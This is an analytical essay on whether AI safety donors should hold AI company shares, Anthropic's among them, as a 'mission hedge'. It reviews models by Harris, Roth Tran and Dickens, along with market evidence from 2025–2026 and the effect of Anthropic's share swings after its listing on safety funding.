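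Harris also corrects a common misunderstanding in *Mission correlation, more than just hedging*, pointing out that the benefit comes from having money when a dollar does more good, which need not be when the world is in a worse state. A space enthusiast might buy SpaceX shares because a successful SpaceX would create better projects to fund. Harris calls this "mission leveraging", since the shares would make good outcomes even better rather than hedge against bad ones. He uses *mission-correlated investing* to cover both. In *Investing for Impact in General Equilibrium* (2021), he suggests that mission correlation may be the main way in which many altruists' investments should differ from other people's.

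Even if a boom would make AI more dangerous, a donor may be wrong to buy AI shares if the same boom would make her money less useful.

### What other donors already hold

The good that a dollar does depends on how much everyone else is spending, so the donor should count other people's holdings as well as her own. Suppose all the donors fund the same work. The best plan for all of them together is then the same as for one donor, with 75% of their combined money in AI shares. The table shows what a donor with 1 unit should do:

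| Other donors' money | Of which in AI shares | Her best holding of AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | None |
| 4 | 4 | −25% |

If the others hold 3 units, all in AI shares, then 75% of the field's 4 units are already in AI shares, and she should keep her whole unit in cash. The field would then have 6.4 units to spend in a boom and 1.6 in a bust.

If the other donors hold 4 units, also all in AI shares, the field is above its target of 3.75 units out of 5, so she should bet against AI shares with a quarter of her money. That leaves her with 0.8 units in the boom and 1.2 in the bust, and the field with 8 and 2. Her bet would hedge the other donors' shares, even though she agrees with them about AI.

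*When to diversify?* reaches a similar conclusion for effective altruists in general. It estimates that a risky asset making up 30% of the movement's money has a large negative mission-correlated return, so other donors should own less of that asset than they otherwise would, or even bet against it. Harris and his co-author published it after FTX collapsed, whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. Anyone who planned to give away cryptocurrency had less to give just as charities were looking for money to replace his.

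These sums should count only money that will go to the same cause. If other donors hold 40 units of AI shares but will give a tenth of them to AI safety, the AI safety donor should treat them as holding 4. This makes a big difference for Anthropic stock, much of which will go to other causes. The donor also has to guess how many promises people will keep. A donor who expects all of the founders' pledge to reach AI safety should hold far fewer AI shares than one who expects a twentieth of it to, if they agree about everything else.

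A donor with $10,000 can't noticeably change what the field spends, so her wealth has almost no effect on *M*. In theory she should put everything into AI shares if the field holds too few, and bet as heavily as she can against them if it holds too many. Harris and his co-author accept that small donors can take more risk than large ones, but not nearly this much. Small accounts limit how much risk anyone can take, the estimates are uncertain, and if every small donor acted this way, their combined bets would overshoot.

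### What has to be true

Mission hedging makes sense only if the donor knows which problem she wants to solve and the shares gain value as that problem gets worse. Money must also still be useful when the problem is bad, and holding the shares must do little harm.

A donor who hedges against one problem ties her wealth to it, but she may later decide that another, such as pandemics, matters more. That is a good reason to hold fewer AI shares. Suppose she can also give to global health, where money counts for 2 whatever happens to AI. In a bust she would give there instead of to AI safety, where money would count for 1. Her money would then count for 4 in a boom and 2 in a bust, and her best holding of AI shares falls from 75% to 42%. Roth Tran didn't formally model foundations with several missions, but she thought they would probably benefit less from hedging because they divide their attention.

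A donor who keeps some AI shares still benefits from being free to switch causes, because she can give her gains elsewhere if AI booms and turns out to be safer than she feared. Donors who give to whatever seems most urgent that year will find it hard to hedge at all, since few investments go up whenever the most urgent problem changes.

The example assumed that the shares boom exactly when money is needed most. Suppose instead that they boom in 65% of the futures where money counts for 4 and in 35% of those where it counts for 1, a correlation of 0.3. The best holding falls in proportion to the correlation, from 75% to about 23%, but the benefit shrinks much faster, from the equivalent of 21% more money to less than 2%. If the shares also returned 5 percentage points less than cash on average, the benefit would be about 0.7%.

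*When to diversify?* assumes the same correlation of 0.3 for AI shares and concludes that a donor concerned only with AI risk might plausibly hold 20% of her money in them. The two answers are close partly by luck, because their other assumptions differ. But with a correlation near 0.3, hedging improves a donor's finances only modestly and wouldn't justify keeping most of a fortune in one company.

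Roth Tran gives two reasons why a dollar might do more good when a problem is worse. Damage may accelerate, as when a species survives losing part of its habitat but dies out when it loses the rest. Or a dollar may achieve more when there is more to fix. An advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps 100,000 people in a country with 10 million smokers and 200,000 in a country with 20 million.

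It's less clear that AI safety works like this. Faster progress could make each safety project more urgent, but it could also leave too little time for any project to finish. In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, Michael Dickens concluded that better diversification would usually do more good than mission hedging, but he considers his assumption about how AI progress changes the value of money a weak point in his model.

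The money also has to be available before the danger arrives. If AI became much more dangerous this winter, during the lock-up, most Anthropic staff could be very rich on paper but unable to spend that wealth. And if a boom brought in governments and many new donors, an extra dollar might do less good than in a bust. That is the case with the weights reversed, where the donor should bet against AI shares.

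### Does owning the shares help the company?

Critics of mission hedging say that buying a company's shares helps the company grow, because more demand raises the share price and a higher price lets the company raise money more cheaply. A donor who buys AI shares to pay for safety work may therefore make the problem slightly worse.

This effect seems to be small on the stock market. Harris (2022), in *Pricing Investor Impact*, estimated that one more dollar of investor demand for a company's shares increases the company's assets by about 3 cents on average, though the figure may vary a lot between companies. *When to diversify?* predicts that the figure is even lower for the largest companies.

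Suppose each extra dollar that an AI company has undoes the good of one dollar of safety spending. In the example, every dollar in AI shares then costs the donor those 3 cents in both futures, and her best holding falls from 75% to about 70%. If each company dollar undid 10 dollars of safety spending, her best holding would be about a third, and at 16 dollars it would be zero. AI companies spend far more than safety donors do, so a ratio near 16 would mean that safety spending was close to hopeless. A ratio below 1 seems more likely to mean that donors are doing something useful, and in that case the objection is correct but changes the answer very little.

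The objection is much stronger when the money goes directly to the company, as it did when Jaan Tallinn and others invested in Anthropic's first round. If the whole dollar reaches the company, a ratio of only about one half is enough to make the best holding zero. The objection is weaker if other investors would have supplied some of that money anyway, as they probably would have, but a startup with few backers can't replace an investor as easily as a listed company can.

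The history of divestment also suggests that trades on the stock market have little effect. Roth Tran reviewed studies of the campaign against companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. One found that only the first in a series of pension fund announcements significantly lowered share prices. Others had conflicting results on whether leaving South Africa raised or lowered a company's share price, and a replication found a small and insignificant effect. The campaign's effect is hard to separate from that of consumer boycotts and other news, so these studies can't rule out an effect, but they don't show a large one.

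If investors know that the donors will spend their gains on fighting the company, the share price may also change. Roth Tran expected no effect if the charity's work doesn't reduce the company's sales, as when a foundation holds oil shares and funds carbon capture research. If a foundation holds tobacco shares and funds anti-smoking campaigns, the price should rise less on good news for the company, and the hedge pays less. Most AI safety research is closer to the carbon example because it makes AI products safer to sell, while a campaign for strict limits on AI training is closer to the tobacco one.

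### Is it wrong to profit from the problem?

Some people object to mission hedging even if it works, because they think it's wrong to profit from harm. The philosopher William Irvine, whose arguments Roth Tran discusses, considered several versions of this view in 1987. He rejected the principles that it is wrong to invest in an evil company and wrong to benefit from other people's wrongdoing. He took more seriously the principle that it is wrong to *enable* wrongdoing unless refusing would have worse consequences.

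Irvine also rejected the excuse that a single investor is too small to matter, since every investor could use it. Roth Tran replies that the test should cover all the foundations that would hold a company's shares in order to fight the harm it does. She thinks that together they probably own too little to help the company, and that they could coordinate to make sure of it.

That reply is weaker for Anthropic than for a tobacco company. Anthropic's charitable stock is about 18% of the company. In one model that Roth Tran cites, green investors must make up at least 20% of the investment in a polluting company before their refusal to hold it makes the company clean up. The comparison is loose, because the model was about pollution, only part of Anthropic's charitable stock will pay for AI safety, and most of the holders earned their shares instead of buying them. But the holders can't assume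 that what they do with their shares makes no difference to the company.

Some donors would find the investment unbearable whatever its financial return. The American Economic Association (2019) gives the example of an anti-tobacco group whose founder's parents died of lung cancer. Roth Tran's full model counts this distaste against the investment, along with lost donations and any help the investment gives the company. Counting it seems fair when the donor is spending her own money, but it is harder to justify when a foundation's managers avoid an investment for their own comfort at the expense of the people the foundation serves.

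Lost donations matter little to many private foundations, since 64% of American ones received no donations in 2011. The Gates Foundation kept its investments after the *Los Angeles Times* ran a 12-part series criticising them in 2007. An AI safety group that raises money from the public has more to lose, and so does a funder that wants both AI companies and their critics to trust it. Moving an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did, removes the most obvious complaint and still lets the money grow with the company.

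Roth Tran suggests that a foundation worried about its reputation could explain the strategy, or use stock options, which pay out when a share price rises but don't require it to own the shares. It could then describe the options as insurance. That might reassure donors, but a critic who thinks the foundation now wants AI companies to succeed would have the same worry about options.

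## Whether AI company shares are a good hedge against AI risk

Holding AI shares as a hedge makes sense only if their price tends to rise when a dollar of safety spending does more good. Nobody has measured that link directly. The most detailed attempt to estimate it is still *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, which Michael Dickens wrote in 2022, four years before Anthropic went public.

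### Dickens's estimate

Dickens imagined a donor who sells a little of an old holding, such as shares in the company that made her rich, and must decide what to buy. She can buy a hedge, such as a basket of AI companies, or a diversified portfolio with *leverage*, which means borrowing to invest more than she has. He asked which purchase does more good with the next dollar, because he expected donors to take at least ten years to move all their money to an ideal portfolio.

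Dickens compared AI shares with a mix of the world's shares and bonds at the same level of risk, a volatility of 30% a year. He expected AI shares to return 7% a year with a volatility of 25%. A donor who borrows a little at 2%, the rate he used, can raise the volatility to 30% and earn about 8%. The mix returns only 5%, but its volatility is 9%, so the donor can borrow much more and earn about 12%. Dickens preferred a *factor portfolio*, which favours cheap shares and shares with recent gains, and he expected it to return about 19% with leverage. On these estimates, AI shares return 4 points a year less than the mix and 11 less than the factor portfolio, before counting their value as a hedge.

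A hedge can make up for a lower expected return if it pays out when money is more useful. Dickens assumed that the good a dollar does grows in proportion to AI progress. He modeled safety research as drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might prevent disaster. If advanced AI takes a long time to arrive, somebody else would probably draw the same idea later, so each draw matters more when time is short.

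He also needed to know how much AI progress varies from year to year, and he tried three stand-ins for it:

| Stand-in for AI progress | What Dickens measured | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Industry revenue | Revenue growth in 66 industries, 1973–2013 | 17.6%, or 19.9% relative to the whole market |
| Benchmark scores | Yearly improvement on AI tests, from chess to image recognition, 1985–2019 | 15.4% |
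| Forecasts | Predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus of when general AI will arrive | 4.3% over time, 8.9% between forecasters |

The estimates run from about 4% to 20% and average 12%. None is very satisfactory. Dickens had 40 years of revenue data, but revenue is only loosely related to dangerous AI. The forecasts are directly relevant, but he had very few of them.

The correlations were low. Across industries, the average correlation between revenue growth and share returns was 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 once he subtracted the movement of the whole market. Benchmark progress had a correlation of 0.17 with an index of chipmakers and 0.15 with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. So chip shares were hardly a better hedge than the market. He couldn't test a basket of AI companies because the funds that held them were too new. He concluded that a simple portfolio would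 have a correlation of 0.3 at best, and he took 0.5 as a rough upper limit for a cleverly built one.

The hedge beat the leveraged world portfolio if AI progress had a volatility of 20% and the correlation was at least 0.25. The minimum correlation rose to 0.3 at 15% volatility and 0.5 at 10%, and below 10% volatility the hedge never did better. It did worse than the factor portfolio even on optimistic assumptions.

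His inputs imply a simple rule that gives the same break-even points. The hedge returns 4 points a year less than the world portfolio, but the donors in his model own no AI shares, so buying some spreads their risk, which is worth about 2.7 points. Hedging has to make up the other 1.3. If volatility is 30% for the hedge and 12% for AI progress, and the correlation between them is 0.3, the hedge's mission-correlated return is 1.1 points, so it falls slightly short of breaking even.

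The 2.7-point figure is based on a *risk aversion* of 2, which means that a donor's last dollar does a quarter as much good when she has twice as much money. Dickens argues for that value in his appendix but lists 1.5 in his main inputs, which would make the hedge look worse.

For a donor who can't borrow, however, Dickens found that the hedge beats the diversified portfolio on most reasonable inputs, because the diversified portfolio loses most of its advantage without leverage. This matters a lot in practice, since he also thought almost no donors in his circle used leverage. But much of the hedge's advantage then comes from being a risky asset with a higher return, and risky shares with no connection to AI would have the same advantage.

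The conclusion also reverses if AI shares beat the stock market. If the other assumptions are unfavourable to the hedge, AI shares need to beat the market by only 1 percentage point a year to overtake the world portfolio, but by 10 points to overtake the factor portfolio. Holding AI shares for that reason would be an ordinary bet on them, not a hedge.

A third possibility is that AI progress becomes far more erratic. One rough estimate, based on the growth in AI model size, put its volatility at 51%, and at that level a correlation of 0.4 would be enough for the hedge to beat the world portfolio. Dickens attributed the high figure mostly to a small sample. A sudden acceleration would also have to come early enough for donors to sell their shares and pay researchers while the research could still help.

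Dickens also tried a version of the model in which donors' wealth keeps growing until transformative AI arrives, and found no plausible inputs that favoured the hedge. He considered asking a bank for a custom contract that pays out when AI progress speeds up, but expected its price to cancel the benefit. He gave a 70% probability that AI safety donors should not mission hedge with their next dollar, and a 20% probability that he had missed a critical consideration.

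### An estimate of 2% a year

A forum commenter's spreadsheet gave a more favorable answer. The commenter assumed that AI companies return 20% a year for ten years if transformative AI comes soon, less than the world market if it comes late, and no more than the market on average. The commenter also assumed that money is ten times as useful if AI comes soon. Under these assumptions, the AI portfolio was worth an extra 2% a year compared with the market.

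That result depends on the AI portfolio growing as fast as the market in the long run despite being much riskier. A volatile investment grows more slowly than its average yearly return, because a 50% loss takes a 100% gain to repair. The shortfall is about half the square of the volatility. If the market grows 5% a year with a volatility of 15%, an AI portfolio with the same average yearly return and a volatility of 30% grows only 1.6%. A reply to the commenter made roughly this correction, which turned the benefit of 2% a year into a loss of 1.1%. If money were 100 times as useful when AI comes soon, the benefit would be 24% a year, even after the correction.

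So the spreadsheet's result is extremely sensitive to a number that people can only guess. A solver built on the same spreadsheet chose a mix of 8% AI shares and 92% world market, using inputs its maker called fairly arbitrary. That is closer to Dickens's view than the headline figure of 2% suggests, since both imply that a small holding may help and a large one probably doesn't.

### What 2025 and 2026 changed

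The most important change is that donors now own AI shares. Dickens assumed that donors had half their money in a few old holdings, half in ordinary investments and none in an AI hedge. If a fifth is instead in AI shares and the rest is split evenly between the other two, the diversification benefit of buying more AI shares falls from 2.7 points a year to about 0.7. Hedging then has to supply the remaining 3.3 points. Even if AI progress has a volatility of 20%, this requires a correlation of about 0.55, which is above the limit Dickens thought likely.

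The fraction of AI safety donors' wealth held in AI company shares is unknown. A fifth is close to the 21% of expected 2026 giving that comes from the three funders with the clearest links to AI companies, but a funder's giving may not reflect its wealth. Anthropic staff's pledges will raise the fraction once the staff can donate their shares.

Anthropic's listing strengthens the case for AI shares as a hedge. Dickens complained that the companies doing the most AI research were giants like Google, whose share price then had little to do with AI. Donors can now buy shares in a company that works only on AI, and its share price should follow the AI industry more closely than Google's did in 2022.

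Borrowing has also become more expensive than the 2% Dickens assumed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) gives an average yield of around 4.25% on long-term US government bonds in 2023 and 2024, and private investors usually pay more than the government does. If a donor borrows at 4.5% and expected returns haven't changed, the leveraged world portfolio earns about 6% and the hedge about 7.5%, so the hedge is the better choice even if it does nothing for AI safety. If all expected returns have risen by as much as the cost of borrowing, the hedge is still 4 points behind. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so higher borrowing costs favor the hedge by an uncertain amount.

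*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) builds a weekly measure of growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026. It draws on 380 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) sold through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to more than 400 models. The paper then measures how closely each company's shares moved with growth in AI use. The fifth of companies whose shares moved with it most went on to beat the fifth whose shares moved with it least by 0.6% a week.

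The gap was still 0.35% per week after adjusting for the rise in semiconductor shares, and 0.34% after excluding the weeks in which leading laboratories released models. This is some evidence that investors can pick shares that follow AI itself and differ from technology shares in general, which Dickens had no way to test.

It doesn't show the correlation his model relies on, though. A gap in average returns shows that the exposed companies did better, but a hedge depends on when they do well. A gap of 0.6% a week compounds to about 37% a year, which is far too much to expect in future. Borri and colleagues suggest that it may partly reflect investors changing their minds about which companies AI would help, and that can't go on forever. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and software developers are probably overrepresented among its users.

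### Capability, profits and safety

A donor who worries about AI risk wants shares that rise and fall with the danger, but share prices are more likely to follow profits, which depend partly on how fast AI becomes more capable. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between the danger and the pace of capability gains, 0.7 between that pace and the industry's profits, and 0.7 between profits and share prices. If nothing else connects the danger to share prices, the correlation between them is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.29, which is well below any of the three.

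The link between AI capability and share prices is the easiest to see. Borri and colleagues found that shares in the most AI-exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7% in the five days around a model release by a leading laboratory, or by 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. New models therefore seem to move these shares, although by less than the shares can move in an ordinary week.

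AI can become more capable without AI companies' profits rising if someone gives the technology away. Björkegren compared 24 releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them, with 23 releases of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved by similar amounts after both. Yet the yield on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. Investors seem to respond to who controls the new technology as well as how good it is.

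His evidence on shares is weaker. In 2023 and 2024, the returns of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were lower around open releases than around closed ones. Over the whole period, Google's and Amazon's returns were slightly higher around open releases, and many of the estimates could be due to chance. The clearest case came on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model. People worried about rapid AI progress had reason to be more worried that week, but a donor who held Nvidia as a hedge lost money.

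The evidence is weakest for a link between safety and share prices. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by the type of AI risk they describe, and tests whether companies more exposed to each type earn different returns. It finds a consistent effect only for misinformation. News coverage is a crude measure of danger, and a real catastrophe would surely move share prices, but the result gives no reason to think that prices reflect the danger beforehand.

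A donor who holds shares in only one company also takes on *single-company risk*, the risk of price swings specific to that company rather than its industry. For example, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic's third day of trading, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and AI-related shares led a broad rally on Wall Street. Anthropic missed out, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Its shares closed about 10% below their first-day close.

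Huang strongly advocates open-weight models, which compete with Claude on price, so the news that pleased Nvidia's shareholders may have been bad for Anthropic's. Or investors may still have been working out what a newly listed company was worth. One day of trading can't show which explanation is right, but a donor who held only Anthropic would have missed the gains that most AI investors made that day.

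Dickens's figures give a rough estimate of how much weaker a hedge one company's shares are than a basket of AI shares. He put the volatility of a typical industry at 25% and of a large company's shares at about 40%. If a company's shares rise and fall one for one with its industry and the rest of their movement is unrelated, their correlation with the industry is 25/40, or about 0.63. If the basket has a correlation of 0.3 with AI progress, a single company's shares would then have a correlation of about 0.19. The benefit of a hedge shrinks roughly with the square of the correlation, so it falls by about 60%. Anthropic's shares may be a better hedge than this estimate implies because its business is more focused on AI than that of most companies in any basket.

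### Five ways AI could go

The table applies this to five equally likely futures. The share prices and the values of a safety dollar are invented to show which assumptions matter. On average, the shares return the same as cash. The hedge helps where shares rise and a dollar does more good than its average of 2.6, or where shares fall and a dollar does less good than average.

| Future | AI share price | Need for safety money (good done by one more dollar) | Sign of the hedge |
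|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress that goes well | Up 80% | Medium (2) | Negative, because the gains turn out to matter less |
| Fast progress that goes badly | Up 80% before the harm | High (4) | Positive, if she spends in time |
| Fast progress whose profits go to rivals or open models | Down 40% | High (4) | Negative |
| An agreed slowdown | Down 40% | Medium (2) | Weakly positive |
| Stalled progress | Down 80% | Low (1) | Positive |

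If the value of money is logarithmic, as in the earlier example with two futures, the donor does best with 32% of her money in AI shares, compared with 75% in that example. The benefit is also much smaller, about as good as having 2% more money for certain.

While progress is fast, she can't tell whether it will go well or badly, so she has to treat the first two futures as one. The shares are up in both, and a dollar does 3 units of good on average across them, which is above 2.6. She is right to want money then, even if it later turns out AI would have gone well without her.

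The type of holding matters most in the third future. If a rival wins the profits, a donor is hedged only if they own a basket of AI companies rather than Anthropic alone. If open models push down the prices that all AI companies can charge, the basket isn't a good hedge either.

It is hardest to estimate how much good a dollar does in an agreed slowdown. Danger grows more slowly, so each dollar may seem less urgent, but research has more time to produce results, and someone has to fund checks that companies and countries keep to the agreement. If a dollar did 4 units of good in a slowdown instead of 2, the best holding of AI shares would fall from 32% to about 15%. Donors who mainly want to help bring about a slowdown and make it work therefore have especially good reason to be wary of AI shares.

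The dispute is about the second future. A 2026 forum post, *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* (EA is effective altruism), argues that donations are needed most if advanced AI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably crash in that case. On that view, donors who own AI shares have the most money when AI goes smoothly and the least when donations are needed most.

Suppose the shares in the example instead lose 80% when fast progress goes badly and gain 240% when it goes well, so their average return still matches cash. The best holding then falls from 32% to about minus 9%, a small bet against AI shares. Whether the hedge works may therefore depend on whether the price falls before or after safety money stops being useful. If it falls only when the harm arrives, a donor who sold the shares and spent the money during the boom has lost nothing.

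The post's main counterargument is that a crash in AI shares more likely means AI is less powerful than people expected. *AI stocks could crash* says more cautiously that, depending on its cause, a crash might mean investors expect less AI deployment in the near term. If so, the shares fall mostly when safety money matters less, as a hedge should. The table supports this, since a safety dollar does 2.3 units of good on average across the three futures where shares fall. The average rises to 2.75 if the shares also fall when fast progress goes badly.

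The post answers the counterargument briefly by pointing to the technical evidence, presumably meaning that AI is plainly becoming more capable. That seems right, but it doesn't show that AI shares would crash before a disaster. If shares crash while capability keeps rising, the most likely reason is that the profits are going somewhere else, as in the third future, which is a different worry from the one in the post.

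Shares also fall for reasons that have little to do with either side of this argument. Investors and analysts blamed the fall in Anthropic's shares in their first week of trading on stretched valuations, the cost of data centres, rising interest rates and a broad fall in technology shares. A fall like that leaves safety donors poorer without changing how dangerous AI is. Such falls are probably the most common kind, and they are one reason to expect only a weak correlation, positive or negative, between AI share prices and AI risk.

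### What investors expect, and the price of insurance

If investors already expect *transformative AI*, meaning AI that enormously changes living standards or threatens human survival, AI shares already cost more because of it, and a donor who buys them gains only if AI progresses faster than investors expect. Share prices alone can't show what investors expect, because a price can rise either when people expect higher profits or when they become willing to pay more for the same profits. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) therefore looked at government bonds, whose payments don't depend on any AI company.

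According to standard theory, interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, because in both cases they have less reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They compared how bond yields moved around those dates with how they moved around randomly chosen dates in the same year.

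Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. The falls remained when the researchers excluded up to three releases or accounted for other economic news.

Investors seem to treat new models as news about the whole economy, but yields moved in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts. Taken literally, that theory implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The second would be strange, since the releases made general AI look closer. Björkegren calculated from an earlier version of the paper that the 2023 and 2024 releases would together have cut the yearly chance of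 extreme outcomes by 3 points, which is hard to believe. When he pooled open and closed releases, the effect on yields was close to zero.

Other explanations don't require investors to be pessimistic. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by economists including Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that AI improves the US government's finances, and so makes its bonds safer, because tax revenue rises with growth while most spending doesn't. It estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. Andrews and Farboodi list this explanation along with two others, in which AI makes the owners of shares richer and they put more of their savings into safe assets. They don't think their data can show which explanation is right.

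A donor holding long-term government bonds would have gained on AI news. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in yield raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 1%. Bonds would also lose less than AI shares if progress stalled. Thirty release dates are too few to build a strategy on, especially since open releases had the opposite effect, but AI shares are not the only asset that has responded to AI progress.

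AI shares may also cost more because investors want them as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models ordinary households who fear that a sudden leap in AI will take away much of their income. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper to his specification. In the model, a leap (a *singularity*) raises total consumption by half but halves the households' share of it, which leaves them 25% poorer, while AI companies' dividends more than triple. Households can't buy founders' stakes or other private AI holdings, so they bid up the AI shares they can buy.

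If the chance of a singularity is 1% a year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. In a year without a singularity, AI shares return about 5.9% and other shares about 9.7%, so the household gives up almost 4 points of return for its insurance. A donor who buys AI shares as a mission hedge gives up the same return, even if she isn't worried about her own income. Dickens's estimate of the return on AI shares doesn't include that cost.

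AI shares are a weaker hedge if a singularity might cause extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the dividends. When Chen assumes that one singularity in five kills everyone, the price of AI shares falls to 20.5 times their dividend and the price of other shares to 12 times. The household in Chen's model wants money after the singularity, when it is poorer, but a safety donor wants it beforehand, while there is still harm to prevent, so the hedge is useful to her only if the share price rises early.

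These figures warrant some caution. Chen reports that one of the paper's three formal results is wrong as written, though that result concerns whether households would block AI development, not the price of AI shares. The prices depend on invented inputs, such as how much income people would lose. His comparison with real prices is also loose, because the technology-heavy index he uses includes many companies that have little to do with AI.

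Donors at Anthropic own the private stakes that the households in his model can't buy. Now that the company has listed, they will be able to sell those stakes, and if he is right about the mechanism, some buyers will want them as insurance. A buyer who fears losing her job to AI may reasonably pay more for an Anthropic share than it is worth to a donor whose shares have a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 with the problem the donor wants to solve.

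## What a fall in AI share prices does to safety budgets

A fall in AI share prices affects salaries at a safety group only after the loss has passed through a donor, often a funder who advises the donor, and then the group's managers. Each of them can absorb some of the loss, delay it or make it worse. The field had a similar shock in 2022, when a fall in Meta's shares shrank the fortune of AI safety's largest donor and the FTX Future Fund, another large funder, collapsed.

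### From share price to payroll

Suppose a donor owns 100,000 AI shares at $100 each and gives a safety group $1 million a year by donating 10,000 of them. The price then falls to $30. If she still gives 10,000 shares, the group gets $300,000. If she wants to keep giving $1 million, she has to donate about 33,000 shares, a third of her holding. Or she may think $30 is too low and give nothing until the price recovers. Waiting is the worst response for the group, and the donors who are most confident in AI companies will be tempted to do it.

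Many donors give through a funder such as Coefficient Giving, which sets a *bar*, the least good per dollar it will accept from a grant. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) explains how the bar depends on a funder's assets. In principle, the funder would rank every grant it could make over the next 50 years by good done per dollar, then fund them from the top until the money ran out. The last grant funded sets the bar. If the assets shrink, the money runs out higher up the list, so the bar rises.

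A higher bar hurts some grantees much more than others. Berger and Favaloro compared a charity that distributes malaria bednets with one that researches new treatments. The bednet charity's first $10 million might score 1,100 in their units and its next $10 million 1,000, since it can buy nets for another region. The research charity might score 2,000 and then 500, because there aren't enough specialists to hire. If the bar rises from 950 to 1,050, the bednet charity loses half its money and the research charity loses nothing.

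An established AI safety laboratory is probably more like the research charity. A new group, or an established group's expansion budget, is more likely to be close to the bar.

When funders raise their bar for grants, a safety group usually isn't affected until it asks for a renewal, and grants often run for a year or more. Redwood Research, with a two-year commitment from Coefficient, could go through a whole crash and recovery before its next application. If the renewal is smaller, the group can spend its reserves. Its managers will probably stop hiring before they lay anyone off, so the first people affected would be those the group would otherwise have hired.

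A fall in AI share prices doesn't affect grants already paid in cash, or cash in a donor-advised fund that has already sold its shares. A promise of 10,000 shares is worth whatever the shares sell for. If a funder has committed a fixed sum for next year, the charity is still owed the full amount, but the funder may have to sell many more shares to pay it.

### Anthropic's first weeks on Nasdaq

Anthropic's shares fell by a third within a week of listing and then rose to a record. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, gives the prices up to 24 November, CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the low the next day, and the German article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) gives the later closes. The last two columns show what the promised shares were worth at each price, in billions of dollars:

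| Date in 2026 | Share price | Staff pledges, company match and Public Benefit Fund | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | 136 | 113 |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | 183 | 152 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 159 | 132 |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | 134 | 111 |
| 25 November, lowest trade | $73.85 | 121 | 100 |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | 151 | 125 |
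| 4 December, close | $126.00 | 207 | 171 |

The combined value of the two columns fell by about $113 billion between the opening trade and the low, then rose by about $156 billion in six trading days. Much of this money will go to causes other than AI safety. If a tenth of the staff's pledges and the match went to safety over ten years, that would be about $580 million a year valued at the November low and $1 billion a year valued at the December close.

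News reports on the fall don't mention any grants cut because of it, and such a cut would be surprising. The lock-up still covered most of the staff's shares, so few charities can have been relying on them to pay November salaries. The largest funder's money comes from Facebook, and a sensible funder wouldn't change its budget because of a few days of trading.

Even at its lowest, the price was also higher than people had planned on before the listing. It was above the $71.43 at which Anthropic's board valued the shares in September and almost three times the $25.91 that staff received in the tender offer. In March, Transformer estimated the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. On the worst day in November, the pledge was worth more than twice that estimate.

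A fall would do more damage once charities begin to plan on the higher price. A group that hired in December because its donors' shares stood at $126 would find those shares worth 41% less if the price returned to its November low. Analysts can't do much to protect the group from this. Three brokers published favourable reports, with price targets of up to $150, on the day the shares first fell below the offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

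The causes of the rebound don't make the next move easier to predict either. The largest daily rise, 15.9%, came on 30 November, after Dario Amodei proposed more government oversight and announced that Anthropic would delay training its next big model by six weeks to make sure it developed the model safely. But MSCI added Anthropic to its global share indexes the same day, which obliges some funds to buy the shares, and an analyst predicted strong growth. It's impossible to tell how much of the rise each of these caused.

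On 4 December, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed revenue targets. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft fell, while Anthropic rose 4.1% as investors decided that its rival's weakness might help it. News like that could make the OpenAI Foundation poorer and donors who hold Anthropic shares richer, so a charity funded by both would have some protection, but not if investors lost faith in the whole industry.

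The next test of the share price is on 15 December, when existing shareholders will be allowed to sell up to 303 million more shares. That is fewer than the nearly 380 million shares that changed hands on 30 November, so the market could probably absorb them, though a rush to sell would push the price down. The lock-up already let certain employees and insiders sell part of their holdings from the first trading day, The Straits Times reported. The founders' sales in the offering raised nearly $2 billion. If their pledge covers 80% of their wealth, as Transformer reported, and not only their remaining shares, they have promised most of this cash to charity too, and a later fall in the share price wouldn't reduce it.

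### The fall in Meta's shares in 2022

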